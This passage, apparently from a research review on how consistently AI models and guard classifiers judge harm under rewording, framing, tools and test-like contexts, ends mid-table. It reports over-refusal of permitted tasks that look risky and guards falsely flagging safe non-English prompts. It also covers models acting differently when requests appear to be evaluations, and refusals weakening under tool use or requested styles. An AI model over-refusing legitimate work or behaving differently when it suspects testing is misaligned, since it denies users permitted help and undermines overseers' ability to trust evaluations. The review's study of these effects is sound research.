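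Temperature scaling also shows a weakness of the average flip rate, which can fall even when no label changes. With *T* = 5, a score of 0.20 becomes 0.43 and a score of 0.90 becomes 0.61. Every score moves towards 0.5 but none crosses it, so every label stays the same. Scaling alone reduced ShieldGemma 2B's average flip rate from 35.0 to 1.0 per cent, a larger fall than the training achieved. This happened because many confidently safe responses moved into the ambiguous band, where they rarely flipped and so lowered that band's rate. Pinneri and Louizos explain this effect and also give the rates for a fixed threshold of 0.5, which are better for comparison.

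### When the paraphrases change the meaning

The training assumes that every version in a set deserves the same score, so a faulty paraphrase teaches the guard to ignore a real difference. Qwen 1.5 4B both wrote and checked the paraphrases, which tends to let its own misreadings through. The researchers tested it as a checker on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Only 64 per cent of the pairs it accepted met the standard for near-equivalence. Requiring it to be at least 98 per cent confident raised this to 92 per cent, but it then accepted fewer than 7 per cent of the pairs that met the standard.

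The figure of 64 per cent probably understates the quality of the training data. Only about a quarter of the test pairs were near-equivalent, whereas most paraphrases a model writes probably are. If 80 per cent of the candidates were near-equivalent and the checker made errors at the same rates, about 96 per cent of those it accepted would be near-equivalent. However, the checker may find its own paraphrases harder to judge, and nobody measured its errors on them.

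One of the study's examples shows that a paraphrase can change a relevant fact. It paraphrases the response "Don't let anyone in" as "Prevent any unauthorized access", which would still let in anyone with permission. Llama Guard 3 8B scored the original 0.21 and the paraphrase 0.90 before training. After training, it scored them 0.12 and 0.44, so it labelled both unsafe.

The researchers present this as an improvement in consistency, but the sentences may have differed in ways that justified different judgments. The rate of correct change could show whether training has made a guard less sensitive to facts such as authorisation, which accuracy on separate responses can't show.

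## What tests of assistants and of moral verdicts have found

Rewording harmful requests has little effect on assistants' average rate of unsafe answers, but it changes which requests get them. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on 370 harmful requests, each in five forms: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages and an indirect question. The average rate of unsafe answers was between 8 and 13 per cent in every form. Yet 5 to 13 per cent of the requests, depending on the model, got a safe answer in the original form and an unsafe one in at least one other.

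Chance explains little of this. The researchers ran the 370 original requests five times on two of the models, and the repeats produced no new unsafe answers. Rewrites that lost the harmful intent also explain little of it. A judge model rated 82 per cent of the indirect questions and 92 to 94 per cent of the other rewrites as keeping that intent. Leaving out the rest lowered the share of requests with an unsafe answer in any form from 27.8 to 25.9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and made no difference for GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V3. The models were also inconsistent on 250 harmless prompts, answering 6 to 18 per cent of them in the original form but refusing them in another.

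Results for indirect wording conflict. Indirect wording lowered DeepSeek-V3's rate of unsafe answers from 18.9 to 6.8 per cent. But in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), Gemma 4 31B answered 52.6 per cent of 647 requests in indirect wording and 1.9 per cent in blunt wording. Indirect wording can take many forms, and some of the rewrites given to DeepSeek-V3 had turned a request for help into an abstract question.

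### Requests with an unclear purpose

Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, tested 20 models on requests where a small change in wording might matter most. They built 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task. For example, a set might ask how bank scam messages win people's trust, once for a course that teaches customers to spot them, once with no stated purpose and once to deceive a customer. Each set also has four paraphrases of the ambiguous version, for 805 prompts in all. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that the three versions matched in task and level of detail. Four people then reviewed the result and judged that 97.8 per cent of the ambiguous prompts had both a plausible innocent use and a plausible harmful one.

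Each set contained five wordings of one ambiguous request. On average, a model answered all five safely in 53 per cent of sets, all five unsafely in 21 per cent, and some safely and others unsafely in 25 per cent.

That flip rate of 25 per cent is higher than the rate for plainly harmful requests, but perhaps not by much. In the 370-request study, an average of 20.5 per cent of requests got an unsafe answer in at least one of the five forms, so at most 20.5 per cent flipped. Requests that got unsafe answers in all five forms did not flip, and their share cannot exceed the unsafe-answer rate of the form with the fewest unsafe answers. Subtracting that rate for each model leaves an average of at least 13 per cent that flipped.

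Some of the flips on ambiguous requests may also be due to chance. Uppaal and colleagues ran 15 of the 20 models at default settings and reported no flip rate for repeated runs. The reviewers' questions did not cover whether the paraphrases kept the meaning. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was weakest on ambiguous prompts. It scored a sample of answers 0.71 points lower than people did on a harm scale from 0 to 3, so unsafe answers may be more common than the results suggest.

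The three versions of each task allow a stricter measure of safety than an average. With *S* equal to 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, and *N* the number of sets,

mean safety = (1/3*N*) Σᵢ (*S*ᵢ,benign + *S*ᵢ,ambiguous + *S*ᵢ,malicious)

triplet safety = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *S*ᵢ,benign · *S*ᵢ,ambiguous · *S*ᵢ,malicious.

The product is 1 only if all three answers are safe. Triplet safety, like group accuracy, therefore depends on whether a model's errors are concentrated in a few sets or spread across many. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar mean safety, but GPT-5.4 had higher triplet safety.

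Unlike group accuracy, triplet safety counts a needless refusal as safe, so a model that refused everything would score 100 per cent. Uppaal and colleagues therefore also multiply safety by helpfulness, as OpenAI's reward for safe completion does. GPT-5.4 had the highest average on this combined score, 0.56, and the average across models was 0.42. No model could be expected to reach 1, because a model can safely give little help with a malicious request.

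### Recognising a risk and acting on it

A model can answer unsafely because it misses the risk, or because it recognises the risk and gives the dangerous detail anyway. To distinguish these causes, Uppaal and colleagues showed each model the ambiguous requests it had answered unsafely, without its earlier answers, and asked whether each called for an unrestricted answer, a limited answer or a refusal. They counted the choice of an unrestricted answer as a failure to detect the risk, and either of the other choices as a failure by the model to carry out its own policy.

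Both failures were common, but their proportions differed between models with similar safety rates. GPT-5.4 more often failed to carry out its policy. Such a model may gain little from more examples of what counts as risky, since it can already identify the risk when asked. But asking which response is appropriate may draw the model's attention to the risk, so the test can't show that the model recognised it when writing its original answer.

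The share of unsafe answers also varied with the kind of answer, which complicates safe completion. About 22 per cent of answers to ambiguous requests stayed on topic but gave only general information, and the grader rated 58 per cent of these unsafe, slightly more than the 52 per cent for answers that did what the user asked. When the model turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that, only 19 per cent were rated unsafe. For the bank message, explaining how scammers create urgency would be a general answer, while advising the user on how to check whether a message really came from the bank would be help with a safer task.

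These figures don't prove that general answers cause more harm, because models may give them in response to the riskiest requests, where any answer on the topic is likely to be unsafe. Still, a lack of step-by-step instructions is poor evidence that an answer is harmless, since a general account can reveal which weakness to exploit.

### Changing the narrator or the question

Researchers can use moral dilemmas to test larger changes in presentation. These tests are about who is to blame for something that has already happened, so the results only partly apply to harm judgments. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote the dilemmas, and GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B judged whether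 the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or gave no verdict.

| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| One trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A remark casting the narrator or the other party in a better or worse light | 10.8% |
| The narrator's point of view | 24.3% |
| The model had to explain before giving its verdict | 22.8% |
| The instructions moved from the user's message to the system message | 22.5% |
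| No instructions and no list of verdicts to choose from | 55.0% |

Even with identical text, three runs disagreed on an average of 8.3 per cent of the dilemmas. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that trivial edits had no effect beyond this noise. But the figure for trivial edits measures how often one new run departs from the usual verdict, and three runs have more chances to disagree. If each dilemma has two likely verdicts, 8.3 per cent disagreement among three runs corresponds to roughly 3 to 6 per cent for a single new run. Trivial edits may therefore have had a small effect, but the change of viewpoint clearly had a much larger one.

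Retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3 per cent of verdicts, and rewriting it as a first-person dilemma without the forum's jargon changed 21.3 per cent. Two reviewers read 100 of the rewritten dilemmas and agreed that every one kept the central conflict, though a rewrite can do that and still leave out relevant facts. There may be reason to trust a third-person account more, because it can read as a neutral description, while a first-person account is one side's version of a quarrel. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that such rewrites can alter how responsible or deliberate someone seems.

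The remarks about the narrator or the other party resemble the unverified claims that people attach to requests. In one dilemma, a man had questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea even though caffeine made her anxious. When the rewrite replaced his closing question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him. Across all the dilemmas, such claims of innocence raised the rate at which models blamed the narrator by 1.9 percentage points.

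Van Nuenen and Sachdeva argue that how a verdict is elicited matters more than anything else they changed. Their figures support this only for the format with no instructions. They tested the formats on a sample with equal numbers of each of four verdicts. In the full collection, more than half the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were by far the most stable. The figures of 22.8 and 22.5 per cent would therefore probably have been lower on the full collection, where changing the viewpoint produced 24.3 per cent.

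Removing the instructions had a much larger effect. The rate of blaming the narrator fell from 38.2 to 9.2 per cent, and 21 per cent of replies to the unaltered dilemmas gave no verdict, because the models tended to offer support and practical advice instead. A classifier had to infer verdicts from these replies. When two people did the same for a sample, they agreed on only 66 per cent of the detailed verdicts, but on 89 per cent when deciding only whether the reply blamed the narrator. Some of the 55 per cent is therefore classification error. Even so, a model's answer to "is this harmful?" may not predict how it will respond to the request itself.

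Four models built to reason at length still changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts on the same sample. QwQ-32B often reconsidered its answer in its written reasoning but was the least stable of the four.

A later study, *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026), found that five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, gave the same verdict on 90 to 100 per cent of paraphrased pairs. This appears to contradict the results above, but the study used only ten pairs, changed only their wording, and offered two verdict options instead of five. With ten pairs, one flip lowers a model's score by 10 points, and a model with no flips could still have a true flip rate of up to about 26 per cent. Across the five models, the verdict stayed the same in 48 of 50 comparisons with reasoning off and 46 of 50 with it on, which is close to the result for trivial edits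 to Reddit dilemmas.

Turning reasoning on changed 1 per cent of the verdicts of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and 9 per cent of Qwen3.5's. Claude used an average of 33 tokens, or short pieces of text, to reason about each dilemma, while Qwen3.5 used 2,639, so Claude's stability is weak evidence of what longer reasoning would do. The models disagreed on 21 of the 100 scenarios. Madur wrote all the scenarios and had nobody else check them, so the paraphrases may not have been equivalent.

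### Giving the assistant tools

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, found that eight open-weight models refused less often when they had tools. A model that refuses a request in a chat has no good reason to carry it out with tools, because the request then allows at least as much harm. For example, an assistant with tools can send the fraudulent bank message itself.

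The researchers kept each harmful request the same and changed the setting. They began with an ordinary chat, then added instructions describing the model as an agent, then showed it the relevant tools but still asked for a reply in words, and finally told it to act. The table gives refusal rates for four of the models.

| Model | Chat | Described as an agent | Tools visible | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
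| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 85.0% | 78.0% |

Describing the model as an agent had little effect on refusal rates. Making the tools visible lowered them in all eight models, even before the models were told to use the tools. From chat to action, refusal rates fell by a total of 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Part of this fall could come from the scoring, because a guard model scored the chat replies, while a program scored the settings with tools by looking for calls to the relevant functions. This difference in scoring is unlikely to explain a fall as large as Llama's.

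Rodríguez and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models. They recorded each model's internal values just before the first word of its reply, averaged them separately for harmful and benign requests, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference gave them a direction along which they could measure how strongly the model represents a new request as harmful. This measure distinguished harmful requests from benign ones both in chats and with tools, but at the same measured strength, a model was more likely to refuse in a chat than with tools.

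This resembles GPT-5.4's failures to carry out its own policy. A test that only checks whether these models can recognise harmful requests would find little wrong with them. The study covers models with up to 70 billion parameters, with reasoning turned off where possible, so it doesn't establish how the leading commercial systems behave.

### Requests that look like tests

Anyone can type that a request is part of a safety test, so this claim should not normally change the model's verdict. If it does, a developer's test results may not show how the model treats the public.

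Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced each of 20 tasks as part of an internal safety evaluation, as a message from a live user or as a standalone request. OLMo 3 7B Instruct refused 59.3 per cent of the time in the supposed evaluation, 55 per cent with the supposed live user and 47.5 per cent with the standalone request. Three other models instead refused less often in the supposed evaluation than with the supposed live user, by 9 to 20 percentage points.

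The difference between the models depends on which judge labels the answers. Most of it disappeared when Llama Guard 3 relabelled them, perhaps because Llama Guard 3 detects unsafe content, while the original judge assessed whether the model had helped with the task. Burnat and Davidson call the study a pilot, and its sample is small. A single task produced 29 of OLMo's 48 harmful answers.

A larger study also found effects that varied from case to case. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open-weight models and found that framing a request as hypothetical reduced outright refusals by 5.8 percentage points. Of 140 framing effects on one set of harmful requests, 21 were statistically significant, and the largest raised compliance by 30 points.

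Models sometimes suggest in their written reasoning that they are being tested, even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful prompts, chosen because they drew such remarks unusually often. The model refused in 34.7 per cent of runs without such a remark, 42.6 per cent of runs in which it suggested that the user was testing its abilities (such as following instructions), and 79.8 per cent of runs in which it suggested that the user was testing its limits.

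Some prompts may draw both more refusals and more remarks about limits. Giving each prompt equal weight reduces that problem, and the three rates become 38.8, 48.7 and 73.6 per cent. Even then, the remark may not cause the refusal, because a model already inclined to refuse may be more likely to describe the request as a test of its limits. Testers who want to know how a model behaves in ordinary use should at least report refusal rates separately for runs with and without such remarks.

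### When the facts change

A model that ignored every change would pass all of these stability tests. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models respond when a relevant fact changes. It has 195 everyday conversations, many with photographs, in which an earlier message makes a later request dangerous. The users mean no harm, so the benchmark tests whether the model notices the hazard.

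For 60 of the conversations, the researchers edited one earlier message so that the danger either remained or disappeared. They kept the final request, the photographs and the assistant's earlier replies the same. In one pair, a garage has a clearance of 2.10 metres and the user's vehicle is either 2.26 or 2.00 metres high. Four models each answered both versions of every conversation three times, giving 180 trials of each version per model. Claude Opus 5.5 then classified each final reply as intervening, supporting the plan, asking for clarification or unclear.

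| Model | Supports the plan, risk present | Supports the plan, risk cleared | Intervenes, then supports the plan once the risk is cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.2% | 85.0% | 66.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 73.3% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7% | 71.1% | 65.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.2% | 84.4% | 72.2% |

The last column gives the share of all 180 trials that had the right change. The models score similarly on it, but GPT-6 Sol more often supported a dangerous plan, while Claude Opus 5.5 more often held back from a safe one. Failing to support a safe plan is not always a mistake, because the model may have had a sensible question to ask. Claude Opus 5.5 also graded its own replies. In a separate check on the main benchmark, its safety judgments matched people's in 89.7 per cent of 300 conversations.

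Deng and colleagues also changed the format while keeping the facts the same. When they put all of a user's messages and photographs into a single request, the average safety rate across 16 models fell only slightly, from 57.4 to 56.2 per cent. Individual models' rates changed much more, from a fall of 10.8 percentage points for MiMo-V2.6-Flash to a rise of 6.5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A model that answers only once also has no chance to give a warning earlier in the conversation, so format isn't the only difference between the two tests.

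Replacing the photographs with written descriptions raised the safety rate for 14 of the 16 models, including by 30.6 points for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. A description can draw attention to a detail that a model would miss in a photograph. A model that fails with the photograph but succeeds with the description may need better vision more than better judgment of harm.

### When permission and appearance disagree

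*AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) varies how risky a task looks separately from whether the agent has permission to do it. Each family of tasks has four versions: an ordinary permitted task, a permitted task that looks risky, a forbidden task that looks routine and an openly harmful one. A permitted task that looks risky could be an employer's approved password test on its own staff. The forbidden task that looks routine could then be sending customers a "routine account update" that collects their passwords. An agent that judged only by appearance would refuse the staff test and send the customer message.

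The researchers tested 17 systems on 1,000 families with simulated tools, and graded the agents' actions as well as their final replies. Human reviewers confirmed the intended contrast between the permitted and forbidden versions in 98 per cent of the families they checked.

| System | Completes permitted tasks that look risky | Blocks forbidden tasks that look routine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
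| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

GPT-5.5 handled both tasks correctly in at most 28.7 per cent of families, even though it almost never carried out a forbidden task.

An agent can also fail a permitted task because it lacks the skill, but results from the two versions of Qwen3.8-27B suggest that lack of skill is not the main obstacle. The "uncensored" version completed 90.2 per cent of the permitted tasks, so a model of that size can do most of them, and the ordinary version's 37.1 per cent probably reflects caution. The software around a model also affected the results. GPT-5.5 completed 36.6 per cent of the permitted tasks when it ran inside OpenClaw, a program that encourages it to keep working until the task is done, and still blocked 99.5 per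 cent of the forbidden ones.

These results are much less encouraging than those from the everyday conversations, where models supported 71 to 85 per cent of plans once the danger had gone. Kimi K3 supported 84.4 per cent of the safe everyday plans but completed only 58.7 per cent of the permitted tasks that looked risky, so newer models can't be the whole explanation. The safe everyday plans no longer look dangerous, for example because the vehicle fits under the garage roof, but an approved test of staff passwords still looks like fraud. The agent also has to finish several steps correctly, which is harder than giving good advice.

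### How people's verdicts change

People's moral verdicts also change with how a dilemma is described, so human answers are not a fixed standard for judging models. Sauter and Schirmer (2026) compared 22 models with 132 people in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. Each dilemma was a choice between following and breaking a moral rule, such as obeying the law. The researchers altered the dilemmas by stating the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victim's suffering vividly or replacing a stranger with someone close, such as a family member.

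In the 20 dilemmas given to people, a close relationship raised the share who chose to break the rule by 12.2 percentage points, vivid suffering by 10.5 and stated benefits by 8.3. Most models also moved towards breaking the rule, typically by 5 to 15 points across the full set of dilemmas, but they responded most to stated benefits. Each person saw only one version of a dilemma, so the survey can't show how many people would have changed their minds.

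A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas did not predict how closely its shifts in verdict matched theirs. OpenHermes 2.5, a small older model, matched people's verdicts on only 35 per cent of the original dilemmas, about what random guessing among the three categories would give. GPT-4o mini matched 65 per cent, but its shifts in response to stated benefits and vivid suffering followed people's less closely than OpenHermes 2.5's did.

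None of these changes was just a paraphrase. Stating a benefit may add a fact, and many people believe they owe more to their family than to strangers. Describing suffering vividly is closer to a change of tone, because the researchers tried to keep the outcome the same. A model that imitated people's response to vivid descriptions would be easier to manipulate, since anyone can add a distressing description to a request.

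The same shifts can enter training data. If one person labels the plain version of a request and another labels the emotional version, their labels may differ even though the facts are the same. Showing both versions to one labeller, with the changed words marked, would at least make the labeller decide whether the change matters.

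## Training on labelled rewordings and on edits that change the verdict

Once people have labelled several versions of a request, a developer can add them all to the supervised fine-tuning data without changing the loss. A rewording gets the same label as the original, and an edit that alters a decisive fact gets the opposite label. Wang and colleagues used only half of this method when they retrained their classifier, adding disguised toxic texts but no edits that change the verdict. Training on either kind of example alone lets the model learn a shortcut that the other kind would prevent.

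Consider a detector that refuses any request containing both "trick" and "password":

| Version of the request | Right verdict | Detector's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A message that tricks a bank customer into giving up a password | Refuse | Refuse |
| The same message, laid out as a table | Refuse | Refuse |
| A message warning a bank customer about tricks for stealing a password | Answer | Refuse |
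| The same warning, laid out as a table | Answer | Refuse |

The detector gives the same verdict whatever the format, so its flip rate is zero. But it refuses both warnings, so its rate of correct change is also zero.

Training on the first two rows alone would do nothing to discourage this. If the detector gives every version the same probability *q* of being harmful, its average loss on those two rows is −log *q*, which falls to zero as *q* approaches 1. On all four rows, the average loss is

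−½ log *q* − ½ log(1 − *q*).

This is never lower than log 2 (about 0.69), the value random guessing would give. The model can only do better by using something that differs between the fraudulent message and the warning.

The model may still learn the wrong difference between harmful and harmless requests. It could learn that the word "warning" means a request is harmless, and then write a fraudulent security warning when asked. More rewordings would correct this, such as a harmful request that contains "warning" and a harmless one that doesn't.

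### Whether the label or the text came first

Writing matched versions takes work, and developers often have only separate examples, each tagged for a feature that shouldn't matter, such as whether the request is part of a story. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) addresses this case. It calls a predictor counterfactually invariant if changing the tagged feature alone would never change its output. Checking this directly requires the other version of each text, but an invariant predictor also has to satisfy a condition that developers can test on ordinary data.

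The condition depends on whether the label caused the text or the text caused the label. A reviewer who has decided on two stars writes a review to explain them, so the label causes the text. When readers vote on whether a review was helpful, the text causes the label. Safety data can arise either way. A developer who asks a language model for 1,000 harmful prompts chooses the label first, while annotators who judge real messages start from the text.

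If the label came first, the model should refuse harmful requests equally often inside and outside stories, and the same should hold for harmless requests. If the text came first, and some outside cause links stories with harm, the model's overall refusal rate should be the same inside and outside stories.

Suppose a developer generates 100 story requests, 60 of them harmful, and 100 plain requests, 20 of them harmful. A perfect model refuses 60 per cent of the story requests and 20 per cent of the plain ones, and it satisfies the condition for data where the label came first. A model that refused both kinds at the same rate would get at least 40 of the 200 requests wrong.

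Veitch and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning BERT, an older language model, on Amazon reviews, with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. In one experiment, where the label came first, they marked common words such as "the" so that the marks helped to predict a review's score. Switching the marks then changed as few as 1.4 per cent of predictions with the matching penalty, but at least 2.8 per cent with the mismatched one. Strong versions of the mismatched penalty also greatly reduced accuracy. In another experiment, the model had to identify the type of product, and the researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews. The mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to this swap than it was with no penalty.

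Of their tests, the one on sentence pairs uses data most like generated safety data. Workers had written sentences to fit a given label, such as "contradiction", and used words like "not" so often for contradictions that a model could use those words as a shortcut to predict the label. The matching penalty greatly improved accuracy on the combination of label and negation where accuracy was worst, but slightly lowered overall accuracy. The mismatched penalty did not help. When the matching penalty was too strong, the model gave every pair the same label, just as a safety model might refuse every request.

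A model can satisfy the condition and still give unstable verdicts, because refusal rates can be equal even when verdicts on individual requests flip. Comparing verdicts on matched versions of the same request avoids this problem. But Veitch and colleagues note that such versions can be hard to obtain and that models may not generalise well from them.

### Early gains that did not always transfer

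Kaushik and colleagues paid workers to rewrite film reviews. A small neural network trained only on original reviews classified 79.3 per cent of other originals correctly but only 55.7 per cent of the rewritten ones, where guessing would get about half right. When trained on both kinds, it classified 81.7 per cent of originals and 92.0 per cent of rewrites correctly. BERT lost less accuracy on the rewritten reviews, but in a task about whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy fell by more than 30 points on edited pairs unless it had also been trained on such pairs.

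Two things besides a better understanding of the task could explain these gains. The combined training set was larger, and the network could have learned the workers' habits, since the rewritten reviews used for training and testing came from the same project.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) compared models trained on the edited data for the sentence task with models trained on a similar amount of ordinary data (*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*). The models trained on edited data generalised no better and were sometimes less robust on difficult examples.

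Narrow editing is a plausible reason. When two workers rewrote the same film review, the places they changed overlapped by only about 25 per cent, so one edit shows a model only some of the words that matter. Later work such as *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) allowed larger edits to try to produce richer data. For harm judgments, a developer should compare training on edited data with training on the same amount of ordinary labelled data, and test the model on edits by people who did not write the training set.

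### Benign twins for harmful prompts

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a July technical report from the company Astroware AI, applies the method on a much larger scale. HaloGuard is a guard model that labels users' prompts, with versions of 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. Its developers wrote a safety policy with 2,940 narrow topics and used language models to generate the training prompts.

Each harmful topic has a benign twin that keeps the subject and, where possible, the alarming vocabulary. The twin replaces the misuse with one of nine legitimate purposes: law, history, science, statistics, journalism, policy, clinical or forensic work, detection or enforcement, and the study of word origins. For the bank message, a twin might be a question about which laws apply to people who send such messages. The source pool contains 155,769 twins. The finished data set has about 1.26 million prompts,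 of which 35 per cent are harmful, 48 per cent are harmless but close to a harmful topic, and the rest are everyday requests.

The developers put a prompt, its twin and all their reworded and translated versions together in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, the guard could train on a harmful prompt and then be tested on its twin, and it might score well just by recognising the topic.

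Across seven benchmarks, the smaller version averaged an F1 score of 90.9, compared with 87.0 for the best competing guard, which has 7 billion parameters. It wrongly flagged 4.3 per cent of safe prompts and missed 9.5 per cent of harmful ones. The larger version scored 92.1, but the report gives two sets of error rates for it: 4.7 per cent false alarms with 7.7 per cent missed harm, and 3.5 per cent false alarms with 9.6 per cent missed harm. It is therefore unclear whether the extra size reduces false alarms or missed harm.

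The comparison is also not fully independent of the training data. The developers modelled the style of their synthetic prompts partly on the training portions of WildGuard, Aegis and ToxicChat, and four of the seven benchmarks come from the same collections.

The developers reviewed 1,420 errors against their own policy and concluded that 77 per cent of the apparent misses were harmless texts that the benchmark had wrongly labelled harmful. Some of their examples are convincing, such as a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you". But a guard trained on a policy will tend to look better when its errors are reviewed against that same policy. The developers attributed only 3 per cent of the false alarms to labelling mistakes, so over-refusal remains a real weakness.

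Results in other languages show how an unbalanced set of versions creates a shortcut. In an early design, the developers translated only the harmful prompts, and the guard learned to treat non-Latin scripts as dangerous. It flagged a Chinese sentence about the nice weather with near certainty. Translating the benign counterparts as well reduced the problem, but the smaller version of the guard still flags 68.5 per cent of safe prompts in Indic languages and 62.7 per cent in Southeast Asian ones.

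The developers blame limited coverage of Indic languages. The balance of safe and unsafe labels can't be the whole cause, because 71 per cent of the Indic training prompts were safe, compared with 55 per cent of the English ones.

These results don't show how much the twins help. *HaloGuard 1.0* doesn't include a run that removes them and keeps everything else the same, so the gains could come from the amount of data, the detailed policy or the everyday prompts.

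### Whether nine purposes become a new shortcut

Anyone can claim that a request is for a history article, but a guard can learn to rely on such claims instead of judging harm if the benign twins nearly always include one of nine purposes and harmful prompts rarely do. Suppose a training set has 1,000 twins, all with a stated purpose, and 1,000 harmful prompts, 50 of which include a false one. A guard that checked only for a stated purpose would label 97.5 per cent of them correctly. Checking for a purpose stops helping only when stated purposes are equally common in the twins and the harmful prompts.

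As a precaution, HaloGuard's developers added role play, claims of authorisation, and educational and research pretexts to both harmful and benign prompts, so that none of these would predict the label. When generating the benign prompts, they also rejected harmful requests disguised as history or fiction. The harmless data also include many prompts besides the twins.

These precautions probably weaken the shortcut, but they don't cover all nine purposes. None of the listed pretexts resembles a statistical question or a question about word origins. The developers also built each twin around four to six real statutes, court cases, agencies or similar references. Someone writing a harmful prompt has little reason to mention a statute, so the mention itself could become a cue.

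The twins also change two things at once. A question about the law differs from a request for a working message in its purpose and in what the answer would let a reader do. Only the second difference reliably justifies a new verdict, and a developer can separate the two by crossing them:

| | Asks for a working scam message | Asks which laws the scam breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **No purpose stated** | Refuse | Answer |
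| **"For a news article"** | Refuse | Answer |

A guard that relies on the stated purpose will get the top right and bottom left cells wrong. Another useful check would be to train the guard without one of the nine purposes and then test it on that purpose. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports neither experiment.

### Pairs and quartets with images

The same design works for images. *SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) started with unsafe images and had a model edit only the feature that broke a written policy. Another model then checked each edit by answering yes-or-no questions about what should have changed and what should have stayed the same. It rejected 72 per cent of the edits, and people rejected 23 per cent of the rest.

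The researchers kept 1,510 pairs. Each of the eight older models they compared labelled at most 73 per cent of the images correctly, and the most common mistake was to label both images in a pair as safe. Adding the edited images to the training data improved small classifiers that had only 2 to 32 examples of each class.

*Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) combines each of two images with each of two requests to make sets of four cases. In one set, the images are close-ups of a lifting sling, and only one shows visible damage. The user asks about either lifting a load with the sling or using it in a lesson with no load. Only lifting with the damaged sling counts as an established risk. A guard that reacts only to the damage will wrongly flag the lesson, and one that reacts only to lifting will treat both slings as equally dangerous.

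Part of their training loss compares the correct arrangement of labels within a group with every other arrangement of the same labels. For a pair in which the guard should refuse one version and answer the other, this becomes

log(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)),

where *a* is the guard's log-odds of refusing the version it should refuse, and *b* is its log-odds of refusing the other. A guard that becomes more cautious about everything raises *a* and *b* equally, so its loss stays the same. Only telling the two versions apart reduces it. This term alone could still leave both versions on the same side of the threshold, as when *a* is 5 and *b* is 2 and the guard refuses both. He and colleagues therefore also train on each label separately.

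The full method raised the F1 score for handling requests, averaged over four possible actions, by 31 points over the starting model. The training also included short written reviews of the evidence and a second training stage, so the gain doesn't measure the value of the quartets alone.

### When a requested style weakens refusals

Asking for an answer as a list or a news story rarely changes how harmful it is, but it can change how an assistant responds. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) took 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks and removed phrases such as "create a list of". Of 36 models, all from early 2025 or before, 32 complied more often with the full requests than with the shortened ones. The size of the effect was not significantly related to a model's size or release date.

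Stripping a request can remove more than its style. For example, one listed request asks for an explanation of how to write an email that tricks people out of their banking details, while the stripped version asks for the email itself. A cleaner check added a style to each of 50 stripped requests, and the effect depended heavily on the style. Across the 36 models, the average rate of harmful answers rose by only 1.5 percentage points for lists, 3.5 for code, 5.1 for legal documents, 10.2 for poems, 13.4 for news stories and 28.7 for Shakespearean English.

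Fine-tuning can greatly increase the effect of a request's style on harmful answers, even when every training example is harmless. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless instructions that asked for a list or a poem. Harmful answers increased most when the harmful request asked for the style used in training. They also increased when requests for lists were worded differently, so the model had learned more than a specific opening phrase. Mixing in instructions without a style greatly reduced the effect. The researchers attribute the effect to the model learning to associate a style with harmless requests when it rarely sees that style elsewhere.

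The SafeStyle defence adds 50 refusals of harmful requests, in the same style, to the fine-tuning data. The table shows, in percentage points, how fine-tuning on 10,000 harmless examples changed Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful answers in each style.

| Style | No refusals added | Refusals in mixed styles | Refusals in the same style |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
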